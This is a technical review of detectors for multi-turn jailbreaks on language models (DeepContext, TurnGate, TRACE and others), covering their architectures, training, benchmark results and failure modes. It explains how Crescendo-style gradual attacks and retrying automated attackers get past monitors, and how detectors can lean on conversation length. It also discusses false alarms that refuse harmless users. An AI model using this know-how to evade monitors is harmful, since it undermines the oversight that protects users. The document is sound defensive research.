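| 9 | whole conversation | 15.5% | 50.8% | 0.704 |
| 9 | one turn | 18.0% | 59.7% | 0.664 |

Scoring the whole conversation gave the higher F1 both times, unlike with GradSafe on Llama. JDPI also raised fewer false alarms when it received earlier messages. One reason may be that false alarms accumulate over turns. With five classifiers, BAGEL flagged 30.7% of harmless prompts in its single-prompt test. If each turn independently had that chance of causing an alarm, BAGEL would flag 84% of harmless five-turn conversations, close to the 89.4% in the table.

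BAGEL's advantage with whole conversations is hard to interpret because its 512-token limit cut off the longer ones, and cutting them off would also have limited any dilution.

None of these settings is close to usable. Based on the reported rates, flagging every conversation in this test would give an F1 of about 0.65, roughly the same as BAGEL with five classifiers. ToxicDetector, which uses hidden states from a language model, had an F1 of 0.647 on whole conversations. It missed 48.6% of the attacks but flagged only 6.7% of the harmless conversations, so an operator might well prefer it to BAGEL despite its lower F1.

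## DeepContext: a detector that keeps a memory across turns

Unlike GradSafe and BAGEL, DeepContext began as a detector for conversations. The security company Highflame developed it to process one turn at a time and carry a fixed-size summary forward, so it doesn't reprocess earlier text. The usual alternatives are to give a large safety model the whole transcript at every turn or to check only a window of recent turns. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the first is slow and expensive, and that an attacker can get around the second by spreading the attack over more turns than the window covers.

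### How the memory works

At each turn *t*, DeepContext takes three steps:

1. An encoder, a fine-tuned version of BERT, converts the turn into a list of 1,024 numbers, *e*ₜ. It gives more weight to words that are relevant to jailbreaks or prompt injection.
2. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory, combines *e*ₜ with the previous state *h*ₜ₋₁ to produce a new state *h*ₜ.
3. A classifier receives the new state and *e*ₜ, and outputs the probability that the conversation is an attack.

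The paper describes the encoder as processing the user's messages, but the sample transcripts also include a score for each of the model's answers, so DeepContext apparently processes both.

The GRU updates its state as follows:

*z*ₜ = σ(*W*_z *e*ₜ + *U*_z *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*_z)

*r*ₜ = σ(*W*_r *e*ₜ + *U*_r *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*_r)

*c*ₜ = tanh(*W* *e*ₜ + *U*(*r*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁) + *b*)

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ

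The network learns every *W*, *U* and *b* in training. The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, tanh gives values between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The *update gate* *z* sets how much of the old state the candidate *c* replaces, and the *reset gate* *r* sets how much the old state influences *c*.

Suppose that the state and each encoded turn were single numbers, with *W* = *U* = 1 and *b* = 0, and that the gates stayed at *z* = 0.5 and *r* = 1. A user opens with a fairly innocent question, encoded as 0.3, and then asks two slightly more pointed ones, each encoded as 0.5:

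| Turn | Encoded turn | Candidate | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | tanh(0.3 + 0) = 0.29 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | tanh(0.5 + 0.15) = 0.57 | 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.5 | tanh(0.5 + 0.36) = 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.53 |

If the classifier flagged any state above 0.5, it would flag the third message. The same message at the start of a conversation would produce a state of only 0.23.

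In the real network, the gates change with every turn. If the user moves to a new subject, encoded as 0, gates of *z* = 0.9 and *r* = 0 reduce the state to 0.05, leaving little trace of the earlier questions. With *z* = 0.1 and *r* = 1, the state stays above 0.5. Training determines which kinds of turn erase the earlier state.

A gradual update can also weaken a strong signal. In the example, a blatant request encoded as 2 would raise the state from 0 to only 0.48 if it came first, because tanh never exceeds 1 and only half of the candidate enters the state. DeepContext therefore passes the current turn directly to the classifier, whose input is

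*R*ₜ = [φ(*h*ₜ); *e*ₜ],

where φ converts the state into a longer list and the semicolon joins the two lists. The classifier can then react to the 2 itself.

DeepContext caught every attack in JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts that includes harmless ones on similar themes, and its precision was 95%. This result is consistent with the direct connection working, but Albrethsen and colleagues didn't test a version without it.

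### Training and results

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. The datasets they name account for roughly 170,000 of these and include recorded attacks, injections aimed at email assistants, and dialogue from film scripts. The full collection is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the training.

The training objective gives more weight to difficult examples. For each conversation, the loss is

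*L* = −(1 − *p*)² log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. The first factor is 0.01 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, so borderline conversations affect the network much more than easy ones. The network went through the data only once, to keep it from memorizing the wording of known attacks.

The test set contained 210 attacks, 35 from each of six collections, and 800 harmless conversations, 200 from each of four. The paper reports precision but not false positive rates, which one can calculate from the other figures. DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, or about 174. Since 86% of its alarms were correct, it must also have flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. The table gives the same calculation for some of the other detectors:

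| Detector | Attacks caught | False positive rate (calculated) | F1 | Average turn of detection | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 0.84 | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 0.67 | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% | 0.67 | 5.03 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 3.4% | 0.65 | 5.73 | 317 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 5.9% | 0.51 | 6.09 | 43 ms |
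| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 1.8% | 0.51 | 3.12 | 64 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 1.8% | 0.19 | 8.00 | 77 ms |

DeepContext missed far fewer attacks than Granite Guardian and GPT-5 nano while flagging nearly the same share of harmless conversations, so its lead doesn't come from a looser threshold. But if one conversation in a thousand were an attack, only about 2% of the conversations it flagged would be attacks.

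Albrethsen and colleagues mention false alarms in complex function-calling chats, where the model uses outside tools. They suspect that the encoder sometimes mistakes complicated technical instructions for code injection attempts. They don't give a false alarm rate for these chats, but it could be as high as 14% if all 28 false alarms came from the test's 200 function-calling conversations. A rate that high would be a serious problem for anyone monitoring an agent.

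The average turn of detection is hard to compare between detectors, because each average presumably covers only the attacks that the detector caught. Qwen3Guard has the lowest average but misses nearly two thirds of the attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues think it catches mainly the obvious ones. The average also doesn't show whether the detector caught an attack in time. In a sample Crescendo attack, the user's first three messages scored below 0.15, and the system blocked the fourth, which scored 0.86. But the model had already written a guide in the previous turn, which scored 0.42 and passed.

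DeepContext is fast enough for live chat. It took 19 milliseconds per turn on both a large data-center GPU and a much cheaper one, and 474 milliseconds without a GPU. Prompt Guard was faster, at 4 milliseconds.

### How much is due to the memory?

Albrethsen and colleagues summarize their result as "state over scale" because the compact DeepContext beat models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found that the larger models did no better with the whole conversation than with its last five turns. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 0.51 with the last five turns and 0.42 with the full history. This drop resembles the dilution that Sheta and Masoudi saw with GradSafe.

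These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the memory, because Albrethsen and colleagues didn't test a version of DeepContext with the same encoder and training data but no GRU. Three of the ten test collections, which supplied 70 of the test attacks and 200 of the harmless conversations, had also supplied different samples for training. DeepContext had therefore already learned from similar conversations, while the other detectors' training data may have resembled the test less closely.

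The attacks were also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns against four and a maximum of 49 against 18. A recurrent network can easily learn to count turns. In the invented example, sending three messages that are each encoded as 0.5 raises the state to 0.23, then 0.43, then 0.58, although the messages never get more suspicious. A longer conversation also gives the detector more opportunities to raise an alarm.

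### Length in PsychoPass

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, showed in June how much difference length can make. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models and tried to predict which ones would succeed. Their method converts each message into a point in a space with up to 4,096 dimensions, so that a conversation becomes a path. It then measures the path's shape, including its total length,

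*L* = Σ ‖*v*ᵢ₊₁ − *v*ᵢ‖,

where *v*ᵢ is the point for message *i*. Other measurements include the distance between the start and the end, and how much the path doubles back.

Simple classifiers separated successful from failed attacks with a ROC-AUC of 0.991, mostly because successful attacks were shorter. An attack stopped when it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack used all eight turns allowed. Removing the number of turns from the classifiers' input made almost no difference, because a path with more steps is usually longer, and *L* became the most important measurement instead.

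Ozmen and Majumdar then took the 2,926 attacks that lasted at least six turns and kept only the first six turns of each. ROC-AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30% of the attacks that the classifiers predicted would succeed did so, compared with 22% of all attacks in this set.

They estimated the contribution of length with a model in which the measurements follow normal distributions. In this model,

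ROC-AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. A ROC-AUC of 0.991 corresponds to *d* = 3.35, and 0.700 corresponds to *d* = 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so shape accounts for 0.74²/3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. This is a rough estimate, partly because the two ROC-AUC figures come from different sets of conversations. Dropping everything shorter than six turns removed the quick successes, which may have differed from the slow ones in more than length.

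The remaining signal appeared early, with a ROC-AUC of 0.61 from only the first two turns, while Llama Guard 4 was at chance. Ozmen and Majumdar hope to use such a signal for early warnings. However, their data contain no harmless conversations, so the result shows only a weak ability to predict which attacks will work. It doesn't show whether the method can tell an attack from ordinary chat.

In PsychoPass, the failed attacks were the longer conversations, whereas in DeepContext's test the attacks were longer than the harmless conversations. A detector could use either difference. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without matching conversation lengths to show the gap.

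### Did DeepContext control for length?

Albrethsen and colleagues didn't match the harmless conversations in DeepContext's test to the attacks in length or topic, and they don't report separate results for short and long conversations. Sheta and Masoudi matched theirs in length. For *SafeDream* (2026), GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic as each attack, with a similar number of turns.

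The paper's figures suggest that DeepContext did more than count turns. On average, it raised the alarm at turn 4.24. A detector that flagged every conversation at turn four would have flagged about half of the harmless ones, because about half lasted at least that long. DeepContext flagged 3.5% of them. Its results on JailbreakBench, where every conversation has one turn, also show that it can recognize some attacks from their content. Length may still have helped with harder cases, such as deciding whether a mildly suspicious conversation should count as an attack.

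Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found an extreme case in a public dataset of 1,800 conversations, where every gradual attack had three user turns and every other conversation had one. Counting turns therefore gave a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. A score that combined three signals, including how far the conversation had moved from its opening topic, reached 0.9999. When they compared the same attacks with 132 harmless three-turn conversations, the score's ROC-AUC fell to 0.083, far worse than guessing, because people chatting normally changed the subject more than the attackers did.

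Mishra and colleagues also built a GRU-based detector, CRA-Net, and tried to keep it from relying on the number of turns. During training, a second network learns to predict the number of turns from the GRU's state, and the GRU learns to make that prediction less accurate. The evidence that this helps is mixed. It raised ROC-AUC from 0.881 to 0.993 on one synthetic benchmark but lowered it from 0.931 to 0.829 on a reworded version. Every conversation in both versions had eight user turns, so neither is a good test of whether the method makes the detector ignore length.

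A more useful test used 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user turns. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic conversations, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.919, so a recurrent detector can use something other than length to tell attacks from harmless conversations. But at a threshold that caught 90% of these attacks, it flagged 16% of the harmless conversations. At the threshold chosen on the synthetic data, it flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations but caught 21% of the attacks.

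The attacks and the harmless conversations in this test also came from different collections, so a detector might partly tell them apart by each collection's style. DeepContext's test has the same problem, because no collection supplied both kinds of conversation, and matching the lengths would not fix it.

### Attention over all the turns

Instead of updating a summary, a detector can keep every message and compare them. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, developed a detector of this kind at Zscaler, another security company. It works at two levels:

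- An encoder processes each message separately, with a marker for who wrote it. It produces one list of 768 numbers that summarizes the message and another list for each of its tokens.
- A second network compares the summaries with one another to find patterns such as escalation or a return to a refused topic. It can also look up individual tokens in any message, then combines the results into one probability.

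Comparing the summaries with each other is called self-attention, and looking up tokens is called cross-attention. In use, the detector does not read the model's final answer, so an operator can run it before the model answers.

Hu and colleagues tested DeepContext on 5,856 attacks and 8,182 harmless conversations. It caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models they compared, caught 78.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations.

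Part of the gap between the detector's F1 of 0.94 and DeepContext's 0.84 arises because attacks made up 42% of this test and 21% of DeepContext's. If DeepContext kept its catch rate and false positive rate on a test with 42% attacks, its F1 would be about 0.88. The two tests also used different conversations, so the remaining gap doesn't show that attention works better than a recurrent state.

Unlike Albrethsen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues did test what happens without the part that connects the turns. They kept the same type of encoder and removed pieces of the second network:

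| Version | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Averaging dilutes the signal from a few suspicious messages in a long conversation. Self-attention restored most of the lost catch rate, and adding the token lookup nearly halved the false alarms. This is better evidence for modeling the relations between turns than anything in the DeepContext paper, but more than half of the test attacks were synthetic, and the training data covered many of the same strategies. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared openings, endings or longer passages with the training data, but this filtering can miss shared strategies.

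The test includes 278 harmless conversations of more than 20 turns, meant to reveal a bias against long conversations, but the paper gives no separate false positive rate for them. The detector flagged about 230 harmless conversations in total, so it may have flagged many of the long ones despite its low overall false positive rate.

Hu and colleagues found that the detector gives late messages much more weight in attacks than in harmless conversations, up to 16 times as much at the 21st message. They take this as a sign that the detector has learned to recognize escalation. The difference in weight could also reflect a difference in length, since a conversation that ends after ten messages has no 21st message to weight.

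### What attention costs

The hierarchical detector accepts up to 24 messages of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total. If a single network processed them together, each attention layer would compare about 37.7 million pairs of tokens. Encoding the messages separately reduces this to about 1.6 million pairs per layer, and the second network adds roughly 154,000 comparisons in each of its layers. An operator who stores the earlier encodings only has to encode the newest message and run the second network again.

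Storing those encodings for a full conversation takes about 4.7 million numbers, whereas DeepContext's three-layer GRU carries about 6,000 from one turn to the next, however long the conversation gets. Hu and colleagues report no processing times, so it isn't clear how their detector's speed compares with DeepContext's 19 milliseconds.

The extra storage lets the detector go back to the exact words of an earlier message. In the newsletter example, Sam's job search doesn't look suspicious when it first comes up, so a recurrent detector may not keep it in its state and couldn't then recover it when the newsletter request arrives. A detector with attention can look the sentence up if it is in one of the last 24 messages and within the first 256 tokens of that message. Since 256 tokens is only about 200 words of English, the detector would never process an instruction on the second page of a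 document the user pasted into the chat.

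## TurnGate: finding the turn at which harm becomes possible

In DeepContext's sample Crescendo attack, the system blocked the user's fourth message, but the model had already written a guide one turn earlier. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) address this timing problem with TurnGate, a detector that tries to identify the turn at which the model's answer would give the user enough to cause harm, and to block that answer.

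Blocking earlier would also stop the attack. However, a student and an attacker may open with the same questions, so a detector that blocks at the first sign of danger will interrupt many students.

### The closure turn

For example, suppose a quiz assistant may give players hints but must not reveal the answer, "whisk". A player learns in the first turn that the word has five letters and in the second that it starts with W. In the third turn, the player asks what kind of thing it is. If the assistant says it's found in most homes, the player still has several words to choose from. If it says it's a kitchen tool, the player can work out the answer by combining the three hints, even though none of them gives it away alone.

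Shen and colleagues call the corresponding turn of an attack the *harmful closure turn*. Before the user sees the answer in turn *t*, TurnGate receives

*x*ₜ = (*q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ, *r*′ₜ),

where each *q* is a user message, each *r* is an answer the user has already received, and *r*′ₜ is the candidate answer, which the model has written but the software has not yet delivered. For a harmful goal *g*, Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) is 1 if all this text contains enough information for a capable person to achieve the goal, and 0 if it doesn't. The closure turn is

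*k* = min{*t* : Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1},

the first turn at which the information is sufficient. If there is no such turn, *k* is infinite. This covers harmless conversations as well as attacks that never get far enough. TurnGate itself doesn't receive *g*, which serves only to label the data.

The quiz also shows why the detector needs the candidate answer. The player's three messages are the same whether the assistant gives the vague hint or the specific one, so a prompt-only detector cannot distinguish the two cases and will either block a harmless hint or let the decisive one through.

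TurnGate runs after the model finishes its answer and before the user sees any of it, so the user has to wait for the whole answer. Constitutional Classifiers++ instead checks answers as the model generates them. *THRD* (2026) describes a defense that evaluates an answer only after delivering it and uses the verdict in the next turn, on the grounds that one partly helpful answer rarely amounts to a complete violation. At the closure turn, however, one answer is enough to complete the violation.

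### Rewards and penalties

TurnGate either passes or blocks each answer, and a block ends the conversation. During training, it receives a reward or penalty for every decision:

| Situation | If it passes the answer | If it blocks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, before the closure turn | reward | penalty that shrinks as closure approaches |
| Attack, at the closure turn | penalty for a miss | reward for a timely block |
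| Harmless conversation | reward | penalty for a false alarm |

The penalty for blocking early, at turn *b*, is *c* × (1 − φ), where *c* is a fixed weight and φ measures how close the block came to the closure turn. Shen and colleagues also use φ to score finished detectors, in three versions:

- strict: φ = 0 for any early block
- linear: φ = *b*/*k*
- squared: φ = (*b*/*k*)²

The project website for *TurnGate* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the closure turn is turn four. A detector that blocks at turn four gets 1 in every version of the score. If it blocks at turn two, it gets 0 in the strict version, 2/4 = 0.5 in the linear one and (2/4)² = 0.25 in the squared one. If it lets the fourth answer through, it gets 0.

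Under the strict version, an early block thus scores no higher than a miss, even though it prevents the harm. The linear version, which Shen and colleagues used to choose between training checkpoints, avoids this.

Setting the reward weights also means deciding how many interrupted conversations are acceptable to prevent one attack. Suppose every weight were 1, with the linear version of φ and no discount for later turns. In the website's example, a detector that blocks on time would earn 3 for its three correct passes and 1 for the block, for a total of 4. One that blocks at turn two would earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One that never blocks would earn 3 − 1 = 2, so training would favor missing the attack over stopping it two turns early. Raising the penalty for a miss from 1 to 5 would lower that total to −2, below the 0.5 for blocking early.

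Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. It first learned to predict the right decision for each turn, with more weight on turns where the reward or penalty was large. They then used reinforcement learning, in which each decision also gets credit for what follows:

*A*ₜ = *R*ₜ + γλ*A*ₜ₊₁

Here *R*ₜ is the normalized reward for turn *t*, *A*ₜ is the total credit for the decision, and γλ reduces the influence of later turns.

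### The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset

This training requires conversations with labeled closure turns, so Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID). They began with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Half of each group was about chemistry and half about cybersecurity.

For each harmful prompt, an automated attacker called CKA-Agent tried to get the information from GPT-5.2 by asking innocuous-looking questions. It chose each question based on the previous answers and went back to an earlier point when it got stuck. After each answer, an evaluator model judged whether the user had enough information to achieve the harmful goal. The conversation ended the first time it judged that they did, and that turn became the closure turn. With 20 conversations per prompt, this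 produced 8,000 attacks.

The same program also held 8,000 harmless conversations that share topics and technical vocabulary with the attacks. TurnGate let one about the sociology of drug trafficking run to the end, while three other monitors each blocked it at a different turn.

These hard negatives make it difficult for a detector to succeed by looking for alarming words. One program generated both kinds of conversation, so a detector also can't rely on differences in style between collections as easily as it could in DeepContext's test. But conversations matched on topic and vocabulary may still differ in length, so counting turns might still help a detector.

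Shen and colleagues set aside 15% of the starting prompts for testing. That gives about 1,200 attacks and 1,200 harmless conversations, but they come from only 60 prompts of each kind, and conversations from the same prompt tend to be similar. The percentages below are therefore less certain than they would be if the conversations were independent.

### Results

The first three detectors in the table are versions of the same Qwen model. The two GPT-5.2 monitors are general models given written instructions but no special training.

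| Detector | Attacks missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the closure turn | Harmless conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 83.4% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained without closure labels | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, messages and answers | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 82.6% |
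| Qwen Guard | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 86.3% |
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Llama Guard passed nearly every conversation, harmful or harmless. TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks at or before the closure turn and scored 0.834 on harmless conversations. The GPT-5.2 monitor that received only the user's messages missed more than twice as many attacks as TurnGate and scored 0.648 on harmless conversations.

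About half of TurnGate's blocks came too early. The average distance between block and closure was 1.02 turns. If that average includes the exact blocks, whose distance is zero, the early blocks came about two turns too soon on average. Early blocks scored an average of 0.46 on the linear version of the score and 0.23 on the squared version, so the website's example, with scores of 0.5 and 0.25, is close to a typical early block.

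The closure labels made a large difference. Shen and colleagues also trained a version on one label per conversation, which taught it which conversations were attacks but not when they became dangerous. That version missed the fewest attacks in the table but blocked 39.1% of the harmless conversations.

Reinforcement learning then cut the misses by 20.2 percentage points. Early blocks rose by 13.1 points and blocks at the exact turn by 7.1, so most of the gain came from blocking more attacks too early, although Shen and colleagues attribute it to more accurate timing. Harmless conversations were barely affected.

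### Does reading the answer help?

The two GPT-5.2 monitors had different instructions as well as different inputs, so comparing them doesn't isolate how much the candidate answer helps. The monitor that received only the user's messages had to judge whether the requests, taken together, served a malicious purpose. The monitor that also received the candidate answer had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. An answer at the closure turn may look harmless by itself, which could explain why the second monitor missed so many attacks despite receiving more information.

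All the trained versions of the Qwen model received the answers, so the results don't show how much TurnGate benefits from reading them. The argument for reading them is still sound, since identical questions can lead to different amounts of disclosure.

The performance of prompted monitors also varies widely with the underlying model. Shen and colleagues tested a monitor that first describes the user's intention and then classifies the description as harmful or benign. It passed 85.4% of harmless conversations with Qwen3-4B, 75.2% with GPT-5.2 and only 2.3% with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. An operator who changes the underlying model would have to retest the monitor.

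### Is one false alarm in six low?

Shen and colleagues say that TurnGate keeps over-refusal low. It blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations in the main test.

Shen and colleagues chose the harmless prompts in this test because they resemble attacks, and most real conversations don't. TurnGate would probably block far fewer requests for recipes or help with a cover letter. But this is untested, because the test included no ordinary traffic such as WildChat, and GradSafe's false alarm rate was much higher on WildChat than on synthetic conversations. For a chemistry tutor or a service that teaches network security, where many legitimate conversations resemble the hard negatives, a false alarm rate of one in six may be realistic.

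Shen and colleagues also trained a separate version of TurnGate on each subject. The chemistry version blocked 2.6% of harmless chemistry conversations and missed 11.8% of attacks, while the cybersecurity version blocked 7.1% and missed 20.8%. The combined detector missed a similar share of attacks but blocked a much larger share of harmless conversations than either. It isn't clear why, but the difference suggests that TurnGate could detect attacks with fewer false alarms.

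Some of the blocks might also be defensible. A conversation is labeled harmless if its starting prompt was harmless, and its closure turn is then set to infinity without a check on whether the information would be enough for some other, harmful goal. The label therefore depends on the user's goal, but TurnGate has only the text to go on, and two people with different goals can receive the same answers.

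### Attackers who keep trying

The main test used recorded conversations, so Shen and colleagues also ran CKA-Agent live against a chat model protected by TurnGate. When TurnGate blocked an answer, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently.

After one round of five attempts, the attack success rate against TurnGate was 26%. After five rounds it was below 68%, compared with about 77% for the intention monitor, while Qwen Guard did little better than no defense. TurnGate was the best of the detectors tested, but a persistent attacker could get past it for many of the goals. Limiting how often a user can retry after a block would therefore help.

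These figures may also overstate how well TurnGate works, because its training data came from CKA-Agent. TurnGate still lowered the success rate of a different attack program, Multi-Agent Jailbreak, but by less. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may have learned the simulated attacker's patterns and suggest adding human testers.

TurnGate also reduced the number of successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro without being retrained. This makes sense because it uses only text, not the chat model's internals. In tests with harmful goals from three other benchmarks, the attack success rate fell in 10 of 12 categories. Malware and hacking was one of the two that didn't improve, which is surprising because half of the training data concerned cybersecurity.

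TurnGate did not transfer well between its two subjects:

| Trained on | Tested on | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 50.3% | 13.7% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 41.2% | 26.1% |

The share of missed attacks more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other, and false alarms on chemistry rose tenfold. Shen and colleagues call this decline in performance moderate. TurnGate still had the best combined score of the detectors in this comparison. An operator concerned about a subject such as fraud or weapons smuggling should expect to need training data on it.

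### How reliable are the closure labels?

A model labeled each attack's closure turn, the turn by which the attack had gathered enough information, and TurnGate's training and scores both depend on those labels. Shen and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check that the information was sufficient at the closure turn and insufficient one turn earlier. They resolved any disagreements but don't say how many there were, and they report no check by human experts.

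Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether attacks succeeded in the live tests. If it tends to mistake fluent but useless technical text for working instructions, the same error could affect both the training labels and the live results, and comparing the two might not reveal it. A chemist might put the closure turn later than the model did, or conclude that some attacks never reached one.

Experts might not agree on an exact turn either, because the turn depends on what the user already knows. In the quiz, a player who has heard elsewhere that the answer is a kitchen tool needs only the first letter and reaches closure at turn two. Shen and colleagues accept that the closure turn can vary with the attacker's knowledge and the choice of judge, and they call the labels empirical estimates.

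*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models support people in crisis, gives a reason for caution about labels for single turns. It measured agreement between clinicians with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 when the clinicians graded the final turn of a conversation but only about 0.03 when they labeled the same conversations turn by turn, and the researchers withdrew an analysis that relied on the turn-by-turn labels. Judging emotional support differs from judging whether instructions are complete, so agreement on closure labels may be much higher. Still, the result shows that people can agree about a conversation as a whole and disagree about where in it something went wrong.

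Label errors would matter most for the split between early and exact blocks. If a label were one turn too late, a correctly timed block would count as early. Since TurnGate's early blocks seem to come about two turns before closure on average, errors of a single turn probably don't explain all of them.

### A window instead of a single turn

Accepting an alarm anywhere within a longer stretch reduces the dependence on an exact turn. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does this for agents with a *harm window*, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets full credit if its first alarm falls inside the window and none if it comes before or after. In one example, the agent sends a deceptive email around message 25 but only sends the stolen data to the attacker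 at message 68, so an alarm at any point in between would count as timely.

The benchmark has about 6,200 recorded conversations, including split-up harmful requests, where the median window is 10 messages long, and injections from tool results, where it is 2. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. By ROC-AUC, which ignores timing, the monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions did very well, scoring 0.95 on split-up requests and 0.99 on injections. When the first alarm had to fall inside the window, every monitor did poorly on the split-up requests, so a wider window evidently doesn't remove the difficulty of timing.

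Windows suit agents because an agent can do damage on the way to its final goal. In MTID, everything before the closure turn counts as harmless. That assumption is also questionable, because a user blocked at the closure turn keeps all the earlier answers and may need only one more piece of information, which another chatbot or a new conversation might supply. Blocking earlier leaves an attacker with less information, but TurnGate's scoring only penalizes early blocks and does not count this benefit.

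*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAST, an early-warning system that estimates after each turn how many turns remain before the conversation becomes unsafe. It warned of 88.3% of the safety failures, on average 2.41 turns in advance, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. The false alarm rate rose from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more. Lin, Qian and colleagues describe TurnGate and similar defenses as largely retrospective, although TurnGate stops the decisive answer before anyone receives it.

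An alarm two turns early thus improves RECAST's score but lowers TurnGate's. Which scoring makes more sense depends on what the operator does with the alarm. Ending a conversation two turns early is unfair to a user who had no bad intentions, but checking the next answers more closely barely affects that user. Conf-Guard instead handles timely stopping by choosing a threshold with a guaranteed catch rate.

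### TRACE: writing out both readings

Shen and colleagues suggest that future versions of TurnGate could offer safe alternatives or ask clarifying questions instead of only passing or blocking. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, published in August, include a middle option of this kind. TRACE has no separate detector. The chat model itself writes an assessment of the conversation before each answer, and the user sees only the answer. The assessment has four steps:

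1. The model lists any signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority.
2. It writes the strongest case that the user's intentions are harmless and the strongest case that they are hostile, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally at a score of 1 or 2, gives only general information at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

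In one example, a composer asks for a melody for an erotic film. The model rated the harmless reading 8 and the hostile one 3, and wrote the melody. STAIR, another defense that reasons before answering, refused because of the topic.

Miah and colleagues argue that a model that writes only one analysis can settle on a verdict too soon and then justify it. In attacks where TRACE rated the hostile reading 5 or 6, its decisions shifted from declining to answering as its rating of the harmless reading rose from 2 to 8. The decisions therefore vary with both ratings, but this doesn't prove that writing out both cases is what makes TRACE effective. A model trained to produce only the final risk score might do as well.

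They trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and tested it against seven multi-turn attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 74.9% without a defense to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for STAIR. Two of the attacks were not in TRACE's training data, and they succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. Crescendo's success rate fell from 74.2% to 14.2%, though STAIR reduced it further, to 10.0%.

TRACE also fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive or sensitive-sounding topics, about the same as the undefended model, while STAIR answered 53.1%. Because these were single prompts, the figure doesn't show how often TRACE would decline during a long, harmless conversation about chemistry, which is the situation MTID tests. TRACE and TurnGate were also tested with different attacks and chat models, so their results can't be compared directly.

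TRACE decides what to do before the current answer exists. The model can then write a cautious answer that fits its decision, but nothing checks whether it does. TurnGate would catch some answers that reveal more than intended, but it requires running a second model.

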